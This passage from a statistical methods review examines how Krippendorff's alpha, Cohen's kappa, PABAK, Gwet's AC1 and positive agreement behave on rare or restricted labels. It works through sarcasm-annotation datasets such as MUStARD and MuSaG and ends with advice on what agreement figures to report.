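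Quarfoot and Levine regard this ranking as a failure of the coefficient, and it is one if the question is how often the raters gave the same answer. But in the team with 20 identical ratings, one rater gave a different answer once and the other two disagreed, so the team's ratings are no evidence that its members could recognise an experienced pilot.

Krippendorff has also proposed a way to check whether a set of labels varies enough to assess reliability. Feng and Zhao respond that low alphas at high raw agreement also occur in data that pass this check. MUStARD's first batch suggests they are right that a lack of variation can't explain every case. Alpha from a sample of 200 clips would be almost no guide to how well the students recognise sarcasm. But in the full batch, 118 clips were called sarcastic by at least one student, enough to show that the students mostly chose different clips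 and that the low kappa reflects real disagreement about the rare label.

Researchers can get more evidence about a rare label by adding clips that are likely to show it. Krippendorff recommends a sample large enough to represent the diversity of the material. But results from a sample enriched this way don't carry over directly to the original material. The attentive pair would have a kappa of 0.65 on a half-sarcastic sample and 0.14 on the sitcom batch, even though their ability to recognise sarcasm is the same in both.

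## Why alpha computed only on items without the attribute misleads

*Multimodal Fusion Interactions* reports a synergy alpha of 0.13 for videos that show the attribute and −0.10 for videos that do not, each calculated on that group alone. Alpha compares disagreement about the same item with the variation across all items in the calculation, so it can be low for a group of similar items even when annotators are careful and mostly agree.

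### Restriction of range

For ratings on a scale, Hughes shows that alpha corresponds to an intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in the ratings that comes from differences between items:

alpha = V(items) / (V(items) + V(error))

V(items) is the variance of the items' true values, and V(error) is the variance of annotators' ratings around those values. According to *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022), Krippendorff's formula estimates this ratio when it uses squared differences.

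Suppose annotators rate sarcasm from 0 to 3 and are typically off by half a point, so V(error) is 0.25. On a mixed set of clips where V(items) is 1, alpha is 0.80. On a set that ranges only from no sarcasm to a hint of it, where V(items) is 0.05, alpha is 0.17, even though the annotators are just as accurate (own calculation with invented values). Statisticians call this effect restriction of range.

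Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives the example of two people who estimate the weights of elephants and mice. Their estimates might agree no better than chance for the elephants alone or the mice alone, but almost perfectly for all the animals together, because both people know that elephants weigh more than mice.

The effect can be large in real data. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) analysed reviewers' scores for 2,076 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 72 reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. The intraclass correlation for a single reviewer was 0.34 and 0.37 in the two full collections. When the researchers kept only the best-rated applications, it was exactly zero in both collections whenever they kept less than 69% of the applications. An earlier study of 25 funded NIH proposals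 had also found zero agreement, and other authors cited it as support for "complete arbitrariness" in peer review.

The restricted range is probably not the only cause of the drop. Erosheva and colleagues picked the best applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which lowers the result further. If quality and reviewers' errors were normally distributed, keeping the best 69% of NIH applications by true quality would reduce agreement from 0.34 to about 0.20, while selecting them by the average of three scores would reduce it to about 0.07 (own calculation). With so few reviewers per application, the estimate can also be exactly zero when the true value is slightly positive.

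*Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* describes simulations by Sackett and colleagues in which restricting the sample also lowered reliability. The loss depended on how the sample had become restricted and was largest under direct restriction, which is selection on the measured quantity itself.

### When every item has the same true label

For yes/no labels, the extreme case is a set of clips that are all sincere. Suppose two annotators each mislabel a clip as sarcastic with probability e, independently. Both say "sarcastic" on a fraction e² of the clips and "sincere" on (1 − e)². Kappa computes expected agreement by multiplying the two annotators' frequencies for each label, which gives the same two values. Observed agreement therefore equals expected agreement, and kappa is zero apart from sampling error, whether e is 1% or 40%.

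The same argument applies when all the clips are sarcastic. The formula for kappa in terms of sensitivity and specificity gives the same result because it contains the factor π(1 − π), which is zero when none or all of the clips are sarcastic.

The table compares two pairs of annotators, one with a sensitivity and specificity of 95% and the other with 80% (own calculation).

| | 95% pair | 80% pair |
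|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement on either kind of clip | 90.5% | 68% |
| Kappa, half the clips sarcastic | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Kappa, sincere clips only | 0 | 0 |
| Kappa, sarcastic clips only | 0 | 0 |

Alpha can even be negative here. For example, if a strict annotator calls 5% of sincere clips sarcastic, a lenient one calls 35% sarcastic, and Cohen's kappa for those clips is zero, alpha is −0.14 (own calculation). Alpha is lower than kappa because it pools the two annotators' labels and so counts their difference in leniency as disagreement.

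Real annotators' mistakes are seldom independent, since some sincere clips sound sarcastic to most people. Kappa among sincere clips is then positive only because the same clips mislead both annotators. If a tenth of the sincere clips sound sarcastic, and each annotator mislabels half of those and 2% of the others, raw agreement is 91% and kappa is 0.33. If training reduced the error rate on the misleading clips to 2% as well, the annotators would be more accurate and raw agreement would rise to 96%, but kappa would fall to zero (own calculation).

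These zeros depend on the baseline. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that some coefficients with other baselines can be positive when annotators draw their labels independently from the same skewed distribution. Such a positive value would not show that the annotators can tell sincere clips apart.

### Sorting items by the annotators' own votes

Researchers rarely know the true label, so they often sort items by majority vote. If three annotators label each item and researchers calculate alpha from the same votes, using only items with an "absent" majority, alpha can't be positive in a large set.

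Suppose that a fraction f of these items has one dissenter who said "present". On each of those items, two of the three pairs disagree, so observed disagreement is

Dₒ = 2f/3.

One in three labels on those items is "present", which makes the overall share of "present" labels f/3. Expected disagreement in a large set is therefore

Dₑ = 2(f/3)(1 − f/3),

and

alpha = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ = −(f/3)/(1 − f/3).

If 30% of the items have a dissenter, alpha is −0.11. If 5% do, it is −0.02, even though annotators agree on nearly everything.

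Alpha is negative because the sorting removes every item on which two annotators said "present". Each "present" label that remains is the only one on its item, so it never matches another. Shuffling the labels across items would occasionally put two of them on the same item, and alpha's chance baseline counts those matches. The majority-present items have the same problem, with "absent" as the label that never matches.

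In MuSaG, the German satire dataset, one annotator dissented on 24 of the 120 statements with a sarcastic majority and on 35 of the 94 with a non-sarcastic majority. Alpha is −0.07 for the first group and −0.14 for the second (own calculation), although Fleiss' kappa for the whole dataset is 0.623. Someone who saw only the two alphas would conclude that the annotators agreed less often than expected by chance on both kinds of statement.

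### The overall figure in the 2023 study

The majority-vote formula doesn't apply directly to the Carnegie Mellon ratings, because the annotators rated synergy, while the classes presumably came from the datasets' existing labels. Restriction of range still affects these ratings, and the study's results indicate how much.

Alpha for synergy was 0.49 across all five datasets, but between −0.07 and −0.03 for each of the three video datasets. For the two datasets of questions about images, *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* gives a single figure of −0.04 and doesn't make clear whether it applies to VQA 2.0, CLEVR or both. Even if it applies to only one and agreement on the other was perfect, the five alphas would average just 0.16 (own calculation).

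The overall 0.49 must therefore reflect differences between the datasets. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), which uses alpha to compare human experts with a language model, explains that an overall alpha is not a simple or weighted average of the alphas for separate categories. Expected disagreement depends on the distribution of labels, which changes when the categories are pooled.

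The average synergy ratings were far apart:

| Dataset | Average synergy (0–5) |
|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | 4.97 |
| CLEVR | 4.76 |
| UR-FUNNY | 2.39 |
| MUStARD | 2.08 |
| MOSEI | 1.51 |

These differences between datasets could produce an alpha of 0.49 by themselves. Alpha would have that value if ratings within each video dataset varied at random with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points (own calculation, assuming alpha with squared differences and equally many items per dataset). The annotators could then agree that image questions need both modalities more than sitcom clips do, without agreeing at all on which sitcom clips need them most. The paper calls the ratings "reasonably reliable" based on the overall figures, but that holds at most for comparisons between datasets.

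Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior*, is more careful with a similar result. Nine experts rated 60 answers, 20 each from a specialised chatbot, a general chatbot and standard health leaflets. The intraclass correlation was 0.93 overall but lower within each source, which Zhang attributes to the narrower range of quality within a source. Zhang therefore bases the main conclusions on differences between the sources and treats comparisons of individual answers as descriptive. The overall figure would have been about 0.89 even if the experts could not distinguish between answers from the same source (own calculation from the published averages and standard deviations).

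The −0.04 for the image questions is harder to interpret, because alpha can be negative despite almost complete agreement when nearly every rating is a 5. If 145 of 150 ratings were 5 and the other five were 4, each on a different item, the average would be 4.97 and alpha −0.03 (own calculation). In *Let's Agree to Disagree*, Checco, Roitero and colleagues give a similar example for yes/no labels, where alpha is zero despite 99 matching "yes" answers and only one disagreement. They object that alpha mixes up agreement among annotators with the reliability of the data.

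But the 2023 paper attributes the −0.04 to one annotator who consistently chose the image's uniqueness over synergy. That is hard to reconcile with its published averages, which are zero for redundancy and both kinds of uniqueness on both image datasets. Since the synergy average is at least 4.76, every annotator must have averaged at least 4.28 on synergy. An annotator who rated the image's uniqueness even higher would have raised the average for that uniqueness to at least 1.4 (own calculation). The text and the averages can't both describe the same ratings, so we don't know whether −0.04 reflects a lack of variation or a real dispute.

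### Two explanations for 0.13 and −0.10

Restriction of range could also explain the gap between videos with and without the attribute. Sarcasm may be obvious from the words or depend on a slight smile, so the right synergy rating for a sarcastic clip could be anywhere between 0 and 5. Sincere clips have no sarcasm to trace to the words, the face or the combination, so the right rating may be about the same for most of them.

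The required difference is modest. Suppose ratings of the same video scatter around its true value with a standard deviation of 1.8 points in both groups. Alpha would be 0.13 if the true values varied with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and zero if they didn't vary (own calculation). Annotators would be equally careful in both groups and would disagree by as much in one as in the other.

Restriction of range can't account for the negative sign, because it only brings alpha down to zero. Chance may have pushed alpha below zero, given how few videos the study probably used. Or the annotators may have used the scale differently. If two annotators average 1 and the third averages 2.5 on a set of similar videos, and each annotator's ratings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 1.4, alpha is −0.10 (own calculation). That would be real disagreement, which the ambiguous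 wording of the synergy question makes more likely.

The range explanation is therefore a hypothesis. Sincere clips might vary more than sarcastic ones, for example if the sample includes affectionate insults alongside plain remarks. The paper doesn't report each group's average difference between two annotators' ratings of the same video, which would help decide between the explanations. Without that figure, we can't conclude from 0.13 and −0.10 that people disagree more when an attribute is absent.

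### A sounder comparison

Computing alpha separately for parts of a dataset is still useful. Artstein recommends reporting agreement for the homogeneous parts as well as for the whole, and describes a study in which four annotators rated the coherence of a virtual character's replies from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.786 overall, 0.794 for direct answers and 0.097 for evasive ones. Artstein concludes that the annotators reliably recognised evasive replies as generally incoherent, but couldn't reliably say which of them were better.

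Artstein also concludes that evasive replies were harder to rate, and the published counts for two of the annotators support this. These two gave the same rating to at least 84% of the direct answers but only 49% of the evasive ones (own calculation). The low alpha alone would not have shown this, since alpha could also be low if the replies were all equally incoherent.

Researchers comparing items with and without an attribute should therefore start with the rate of disagreement in each group and an interval around it. To express the rates on alpha's scale, they can divide both by the same expected disagreement, calculated from all items. Artstein mentions a study of head nods and smiles in video that did this for individual clips. Alpha for head nods ranged from −0.16 to 0.99 across clips, probably because nods are harder to detect on some people than on others.

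For MuSaG, the two methods give very different pictures (own calculations, treating the statements as a random sample):

| | Sarcastic majority | Non-sarcastic majority |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that disagree | 13% | 25% |
| 95% interval | 9–19% | 19–32% |
| Alpha, separate baselines | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| Alpha, common baseline | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The last two alphas average to the published 0.623 when weighted by the number of statements. They contain no more information than the disagreement rates, and they would change if the dataset had a different mix of sarcastic and sincere statements. Menzner and Leidner therefore describe single-item values computed on a common baseline as diagnostics relative to the whole collection, not as independent estimates of reliability.

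Sorting items by the annotators' own votes biases the comparison even with a common baseline. Suppose 10% of clips are sarcastic and three annotators are each right 90% of the time on both kinds, with independent errors. Any two of them disagree on 18% of the sarcastic clips and 18% of the others. But if the majority vote decides which clips count as sarcastic, the rates become 26% and 17% (own calculation). The rarer class appears to cause more disagreement because the majority got a larger share of its clips wrong, and one annotator usually disagreed with the other two on those clips.

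To avoid this, someone other than the annotators being compared should decide whether the attribute is present. A separate group of annotators would be ideal, but three labels per item allow a rough version. For each pair of annotators, the third annotator's label determines the item's class. If annotators are equally accurate on both classes and make independent errors, this method creates no false gap between the classes.

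In MuSaG, the other two annotators disagreed 13% of the time when the third said "sarcastic" and 26% of the time when the third said "not sarcastic". The 95% interval for the difference is about 3 to 23 percentage points (own calculation from the published counts). The majority vote therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap in this dataset, and the annotators probably did disagree more about statements without sarcasm.

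The method assumes that annotators are about equally willing to label an item "sarcastic", which may not hold for the twelve people who labelled MuSaG. The third annotator's mistakes also put some items in the wrong class, which tends to make any real gap look smaller. And the result may be specific to satire, since viewers of the acted RISC scenes made more errors on the sarcastic remarks.

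## Other measures of agreement and what to report

For MUStARD's first batch of sitcom clips, the agreement between the two students is 0.15, 0.16, 0.96, 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the measure. All five values come from the same reconstructed table, in which the students agreed that 10 clips were sarcastic and 5,766 were not, and disagreed about 108. A researcher can easily choose a measure that gives a high figure, so readers need to know what each measure counts.

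### Positive and negative agreement

Positive agreement is the share of "sarcastic" labels that the other annotator matched. If both annotators call a clips sarcastic and they disagree about m clips,

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + m).

The students used "sarcastic" 128 times, and 20 of those labels were on the 10 clips they both labelled sarcastic, so positive agreement is 20/128 = 0.16. Negative agreement, the same share for "not sarcastic", is 11,532/11,640 = 0.99 (own calculations from the reconstructed table).

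Neither figure includes a correction for chance, but both are closely related to alpha. Let p be the share of all labels that are "sarcastic" and D the share of clips on which two annotators disagree. Then

positive agreement = 1 − D / (2p)

negative agreement = 1 − D / (2(1 − p)).

The amounts by which the two fall short of 1 add up to D / (2p(1 − p)), which is what alpha subtracts from 1 in a large collection. Therefore

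alpha = positive agreement + negative agreement − 1.

When a label is rare, negative agreement is close to 1, so alpha is close to positive agreement. For MUStARD, positive agreement is 0.156 and negative agreement is 0.991, so alpha is 0.156 + 0.991 − 1 = 0.147. Cohen's kappa equals alpha if both annotators use the label equally often, so the "paradox" of a low kappa at 98% raw agreement mostly reflects low positive agreement.

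The formulas also work for three annotators if we count pairs of labels. From the published counts for MuSaG, the German satire dataset, we calculated a positive agreement of 0.84 and a negative agreement of 0.78. Subtracting 1 from their unrounded sum, 1.623, gives the published kappa of 0.623.

### PABAK and Gwet's AC1

PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, replaces kappa's baseline with a fixed 0.5, as if both annotators had tossed a coin for every clip:

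PABAK = 2 × raw agreement − 1.

PABAK for MUStARD is 0.96. *Counting on Consensus* lists an older measure, Bennett's S from 1954, which equals PABAK for yes/no labels. PABAK depends only on raw agreement, so it adds no further information.

Gwet's AC1 is based on a different idea of chance. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, set out the reasoning. Each annotator is certain about some clips and tosses a fair coin for the others. A match counts as chance only if at least one annotator tossed a coin, and half of those clips will match. Nobody can observe how often annotators guess, so Gwet estimates it from the balance of the labels, as 4p(1 − p). This is 1 when half the labels are "sarcastic" and close to 0 when almost none are. Half of it is the baseline:

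AC1 = (raw agreement − 2p(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p(1 − p)).

For MUStARD the baseline is 2.2%, and AC1 is 0.98.

The main argument for both measures is that prevalence affects them less. The table shows results for two annotators, each with 95% sensitivity and specificity, who make independent errors (own calculation).

| Truly sarcastic clips | Raw agreement | PABAK | AC1 | Kappa | Positive agreement |
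|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The annotators are equally accurate in every row, so someone comparing annotators across datasets might prefer PABAK, which doesn't change, or AC1, which changes little. AC1 also doesn't assume that annotators guess on every clip, an assumption that critics of kappa find implausible.

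But this stability depends on annotators being equally good at recognising sarcasm and sincerity. If they recognise only 60% of sarcastic clips but 99% of the others, PABAK rises from 0.50 when half the clips are sarcastic to 0.95 when 1% are, and AC1 rises from 0.57 to 0.97 (own calculation). The rarer sarcasm is, the less the annotators' frequent failure to recognise it lowers either measure.

### A simulation and an experiment

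Quarfoot and Levine tested how much five measures depend on the distribution of scores. In their simulation, eight raters scored 100 items on scales of 4 to 11 points. The first rater's scores followed one of six distributions, some balanced and some skewed, and the other raters' scores scattered around the first rater's in one of six patterns. Quarfoot and Levine repeated each combination 500 times.

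When the other raters' scores on the nine-point scale were close to the first rater's, alpha ranged from 0.43 to 0.94 depending only on the distribution. AC2, the version of AC1 for graded scales, stayed between 0.87 and 0.92. An alpha of 0.7 could come from any of the five patterns in which the raters' scores were related.

Quarfoot and Levine found similar gaps in real data. Eight experts rated 12 geometry problems on several qualities, including how likely a problem was to give students a positive view of mathematics. For that quality, alpha and two kappas were between 0.17 and 0.20, while the other two measures were 0.61 and 0.71.

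They recommend AC2 and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which equals PABAK for yes/no labels. However, alpha is designed to fall when items differ less, and the simulation did not include yes/no labels.

Its test of random scoring also favoured the recommended measures. The other seven raters used all points of the scale equally often, even when the first rater's scores were skewed, whereas inattentive annotators are more likely to keep giving the common answer. Menzner and Leidner simulated behaviour closer to this, with annotators who marked each attribute present 20% of the time regardless of the item. The alpha-type coefficient was about zero, but PABAK was 0.36 and AC1 was 0.53.

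AC1 also outperformed alpha in the bar-length experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The table compares four of the seven measures they tested. The last column covers only sessions with two possible answers, where true reliability averaged 0.54.

| Measure | Variation in true reliability explained | Average error | Average with two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 84% | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| AC1 | 72% | 0.09 | 0.47 |
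| Bennett's S | 69% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Alpha | 31% | 0.32 | 0.23 |

AC1 had the smallest average error, but Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to mistaken assumptions that happened to offset each other. On average, AC1 was too low with two possible answers and too high with eight (0.66 against a true reliability of 0.58). On the hardest bars, where true reliability was 0.14, alpha (0.02) was closer than AC1 (0.39).

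This comparison favours raw agreement, because the study defines true reliability as raw agreement minus agreement due to guessing. Guessing accounted for only 13 percentage points of raw agreement on average.

Unlike this definition, chance-corrected coefficients also divide by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A coefficient that removed exactly the right amount of chance agreement would therefore be about 0.64 on the experiment's averages, instead of the "true" 0.56 (own calculation).

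Zhao and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their participants made only visual judgements, and each session had two raters. The participants also knew nothing about how common each answer was. An annotator watching a sitcom expects most lines to be sincere and may answer "not sarcastic" when in doubt. The experiment doesn't show how the measures behave when raters favour the common label in their guesses.

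### When a high AC1 means little

Vach and Gerke point out that AC1's baseline, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two unrelated labels differ. AC1 therefore subtracts expected disagreement, whereas kappa subtracts expected agreement. For MUStARD, the baseline is 97.8% for kappa and 2.2% for AC1.

As a result, AC1 rises with skew when raw agreement stays the same. If two annotators disagree about 50 of 1,000 clips and half their labels are "sarcastic", AC1 is 0.90. If they disagree about the same number of clips but only 2.5% of their labels are "sarcastic", AC1 is 0.95, although they never both call the same clip sarcastic (own calculation). In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each give a positive rating to 90% of items and disagree as often as those frequencies allow. AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

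AC1 can also be close to 1 when two people's labels are unrelated. The next table compares MUStARD's students with two people who label clips at random but use "sarcastic" as often as the students did (own calculation).

| Measure | The students | Random labels | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.98 | 0.98 | Share of clips with matching labels |
| Positive agreement | 0.16 | 0.01 | Share of "sarcastic" labels matched |
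| Negative agreement | 0.99 | 0.99 | Share of "not sarcastic" labels matched |
| Kappa | 0.15 | 0.00 | Agreement beyond that of unrelated labels |
| PABAK | 0.96 | 0.96 | Agreement beyond that of coin tosses |
| AC1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Agreement beyond Gwet's estimate of guessing |

Only positive agreement and kappa distinguish the students from people who never watched the clips.

Gwet's model of guessing also fits this batch poorly, because the chance correction behind the AC1 of 0.98 implies that nearly every "sarcastic" label was a guess. Under the model, at least one student guessed at random between the two labels on 4.3% of the clips, or about 253. Half of those guesses would be "sarcastic", which would account for about 127 of the students' 128 "sarcastic" labels (own calculation).

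Vach and Gerke conclude that AC1 is no substitute for kappa, and that researchers shouldn't describe it with Landis and Koch's labels, such as "substantial", which were meant for kappa. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a video benchmark for AI models, uses these labels for AC1 in its quality checks, in which a second annotator reviewed decisions about whether items were acceptable. For surgery videos, raw agreement was 83% and AC1 was 0.782, or "substantial". Kappa would be only about 0.2, or between 0.1 and 0.3 allowing for rounding (own calculation, assuming two possible decisions and equal rejection rates), so the annotators probably often rejected different items.

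*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of posts about the #Keep4o backlash, handles the problem better. Two coders labelled 1,482 posts yes or no for each of ten themes, some of them rare. Raw agreement averaged 94.9%, AC1 0.93 and alpha about 0.51. The study uses AC1 as its main measure and describes the low alphas for the rarest themes as misleading. But it also reports positive agreement, so readers can check whether the coders applied the rare themes to the same posts.

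The choice of measure matters much less when a label is common. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), pairs of coders labelled 120 articles, about 61% of which had the attribute. Raw agreement was 87.5%, kappa was 0.74, PABAK was 0.75 and AC1 was 0.76.

Sometimes there are too few positives for any measure to be useful. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), AI models judged chatbot answers in six languages, including whether the chatbot had refused to answer. For two of the models, the refusal judgements matched across languages 99.89% of the time on one set of 300 answers, but alpha was 0.00. A single "yes" among 1,800 labels would produce exactly these figures (own calculation, assuming the percentage counts pairs of languages). If there was only one positive label, neither figure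 shows whether a model recognises refusals consistently.

### Several attributes at once

Annotators often label several attributes of the same clip, such as sarcasm, humour and anger. Menzner and Leidner's framework, Multi-Label Agreement, compares two annotators' answers on every attribute and calculates the share that match. It then averages this share across items and pairs of annotators, and corrects for chance with a chosen baseline.

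They prove that the resulting coefficient is a weighted average of the coefficients for the separate attributes. With the alpha-type baseline, an attribute with prevalence p has weight 2p(1 − p), so rare attributes count least. With AC1, the weight is p² + (1 − p)², so rare attributes count most. PABAK weights all attributes equally.

Suppose annotators mark humour in 40% of clips with an alpha of 0.80, and sarcasm in 2% with an alpha of 0.20. The table shows the effect of each baseline (own calculation).

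| Baseline | Humour | Sarcasm | Weight of sarcasm | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-type | 0.80 | 0.20 | 8% | 0.75 |
| PABAK | 0.81 | 0.94 | 50% | 0.87 |
| AC1 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 65% | 0.91 |

The annotators seldom call the same clips sarcastic, but none of the combined figures shows this, because the alpha-type figure gives sarcasm little weight and the other two give it a high score. A combined coefficient should therefore always come with a separate result for each attribute.

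Unused attributes can raise PABAK and AC1 too. In Menzner and Leidner's worked example, three annotators looked for 31 types of bias in four sentences and never used 20 of the types. Excluding the unused types lowered AC1 from 0.90 to 0.65 and PABAK from 0.83 to 0.52, but the alpha-type coefficient stayed at 0.23. Given how few labels the annotators used, AC1 for all 31 types could not have been below 0.83, however little they agreed.

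Whether a label that neither annotator chose should count as agreement depends on the task. Menzner and Leidner contrast an engineer checking an aircraft for a list of possible defects with people looking at a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. The engineer's unticked boxes are useful information. The viewers would all agree that the drawing shows no horse, but adding "horse" to their list of labels would raise their measured agreement without making them any more reliable about rabbits and ducks.

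MUStARD's student annotators answered a question about sarcasm for every clip, so a "no" meant they had judged the clip not sarcastic. Annotators who pick from a menu of thirty emotions may never have considered most of them, so leaving an emotion unselected may not mean they judged it absent.

If agreement that a label doesn't apply isn't informative, researchers can use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels both annotators chose by the number at least one chose. Suppose there are ten labels, and one annotator chooses "sarcasm" and "humour" while the other chooses only "humour". They agree on nine of the ten labels, but the Jaccard index is 1/2.

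MASI, which Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2006, multiplies the Jaccard index by a factor that depends on how the two sets overlap. The factor is 1 for identical sets, 2/3 if one set contains the other, and 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks. In the example, MASI is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. If the second annotator had chosen "humour" and "anger", MASI would be 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

Neither Jaccard nor MASI corrects for chance. In Menzner and Leidner's simulations, unrelated labels had an average MASI similarity of 0.35 when annotators marked each attribute 20% of the time, and 0.79 when they marked it 80% of the time. Researchers can correct for chance by using Jaccard or MASI to measure disagreement within alpha.

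Researchers who use the Jaccard index have to decide how to treat clips that neither annotator labels, because the index is then 0/0. Counting these clips as perfect agreement includes shared absences, which the index otherwise ignores, and most clips may be unlabelled when every attribute is rare.

### Distances between ratings

For graded ratings, it also helps to know how far apart annotators are. In *Another Approach to Agreement Measurement and Prediction with Emotion Annotations*, Du and Hoste (2025) propose the Absolute Annotation Difference, the distance between two annotators' ratings of the same clip. For emotion labels such as "joy", they first place each label on a plane by its average valence and arousal (how calm or excited it is), then measure the distance between the points.

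Four students rated the valence of the 94 clips from the Ghent pilot on a five-point scale. With words, sound and picture together, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.27, but 50% of the pairs of ratings were identical and another 38% were one point apart. Du and Hoste conclude that most disagreement was about the strength of a feeling, not about whether it was positive or negative.

Although 88% of pairs of ratings were within one point, much of this agreement could be due to chance, because a five-point scale leaves little room for large differences. If the ratings had been shuffled among the clips, at least 56% of pairs would still have been within one point (own calculation from the published kappa and alpha).

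The differences between ratings can also help to interpret alpha. Alpha calculated with squared differences was higher for the full clips than for the sound alone (0.52 against 0.48), although fewer pairs of ratings were within one point. It was higher because the ratings varied more overall, which raised the expected squared difference from about 1.8 to 2.0 (own calculation). Du and Hoste suggest that disagreement in the full clips may have been less severe, but the average squared difference in their published distribution was slightly larger for the full clips (0.95 against 0.91).

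### What to report

*Counting on Consensus* cites Klie and colleagues' review of 591 language datasets, which found that many papers report kappa-type figures without considering label imbalance, sample size or the annotators' expertise. The following procedure for a yes/no attribute would avoid most of the problems above.

1. Choose the main measure before looking at the results. Menzner and Leidner warn against picking whichever coefficient is most favourable. If the aim is to find a rare attribute, positive agreement is the most direct measure. If the aim is to know how often a second annotator would change a label, raw agreement is enough.
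2. Publish the full table of labels: how many clips both annotators marked present, how many both marked absent, and how many only A or only B marked present. Readers can calculate every measure in this section from those four numbers. With more annotators, publish the individual labels.
3. Report the prevalence, positive agreement, negative agreement and alpha. PABAK and AC1 are optional, but they shouldn't replace these figures.
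4. Give a bootstrap interval, which comes from repeatedly redrawing the clips with replacement, for positive agreement and alpha. Recalculate alpha's expected disagreement for each draw as well. For MUStARD's first batch, positive agreement of 0.16 has an interval of about 0.07 to 0.24 (own calculation, using an approximation instead of a bootstrap).
5. Say who labelled which clips, what training they had and whether they worked independently.

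In a large collection where both annotators use a rare label equally often, alpha and kappa fall by the same amount. *Counting on Consensus* rates alpha's sensitivity to imbalance as "moderate" and kappa's as "high", which may leave readers with the mistaken impression that alpha solves the problem of rare labels.

Researchers can still estimate raw agreement if annotators did not all label the same clips. *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (Nørregaard and Derczynski, 2022) shows that averaging the agreement on each clip with at least two labels gives an unbiased estimate, as long as the missing labels are unrelated to how much people disagree about a clip. That condition fails if annotators skip the clips they find difficult.

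### Finding enough positives

A random sample is often too small to measure agreement on a rare attribute. If 2% of clips are sarcastic, a sample of 500 contains 10 sarcastic clips on average, usually between 4 and 17. Even if we knew which 10 were sarcastic and an annotator recognised 8 of them, the 95% interval for that annotator's sensitivity would run from 44% to 97%. To get about 100 sarcastic clips, annotators would have to label 5,000 (own calculations).

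Researchers can save work by oversampling clips that are likely to be sarcastic and correcting for this in the analysis. Suppose a collection has 10,000 clips, and a rough filter, such as a sarcasm-detection model, flags 1,000 of them. Two annotators label 250 random clips from the flagged group and 250 from the rest. Each flagged clip in the sample represents four clips in the collection, and each of the others represents 36. The table gives invented results.

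| | Both "sarcastic" | Disagree | Both "not sarcastic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged sample | 30 | 20 | 200 |
| Unflagged sample | 1 | 4 | 245 |
| Weighted to the collection | 156 | 224 | 9,620 |

The first weighted figure, for example, is 30 × 4 + 1 × 36 = 156. Weighting lowers positive agreement from 0.72 to 0.58 and alpha from 0.69 to 0.57 (own calculation). The weighted values apply to the original collection.

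The unflagged clips are still necessary, because the filter misses some sarcasm, probably including the subtler kind that annotators also find hard. But they strongly affect the result. If the annotators had disagreed about the one unflagged clip that both called sarcastic, weighted positive agreement would have been 0.48 instead of 0.58. A bootstrap should therefore draw flagged and unflagged clips separately, so that the interval reflects this uncertainty. If the interval is too wide, labelling more unflagged clips will usually narrow it most.

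Annotators should see the two groups in random order, without knowing which clips the filter flagged. Even then, they will come across sarcasm more often than in the original collection, which may change how readily they use the label. Weighting can't correct for that, but researchers can check for it by having the same annotators label an ordinary random sample first. They can then compare how often the annotators label unflagged clips sarcastic in the two samples.

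## Disagreement as error and disagreement as a different reading

The label for the flat compliment from MUStARD could record what the speaker intended or how viewers hear the line, and that choice determines whether an annotator can be wrong about it. Researchers therefore have to decide what makes a label correct before they can call a disagreement an error.

### What makes a label true

Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, labelled tweets by the speaker's intention. They asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. Contributors had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it sincerely, but did not have to explain why the others were sincere. A linguist removed tweets with unclear explanations. After all checks, 777 of the 1,236 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 of the 3,708 non-sarcastic tweets remained.

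Authors can also use "sarcastic" loosely. The linguist classed only 324 of the 777 tweets as sarcasm in the narrow sense of criticising someone by saying the opposite of what is true. Others were irony without a target, exaggerations or rhetorical questions. A reader who doesn't call an exaggeration sarcastic may understand the author and still label the tweet differently.

Hashtags such as #sarcasm are an easier way to identify intention. In an older collection that Oprea and Magdy checked, annotators judged tweets after researchers had removed the tags, and they labelled 58% of the originally tagged tweets non-sarcastic. Some writers use the tag only to name the topic, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!". A missing tag is also weak evidence that a tweet is not sarcastic, since none of the tweets in iSarcasm had one, including the sarcastic ones.

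Humour datasets often rely on the audience's reaction instead. For the humorous class in *UR-FUNNY*, Hasan, Rahman and colleagues (2019) took 8,257 sentences from TED talks that come directly before a laughter marker in the transcript. For the "non-humor" class, they drew the same number at random from sentences in the same talks that are not directly followed by a laughter marker. This class can include jokes that got no laugh and the set-up of a joke whose laugh comes a sentence later.

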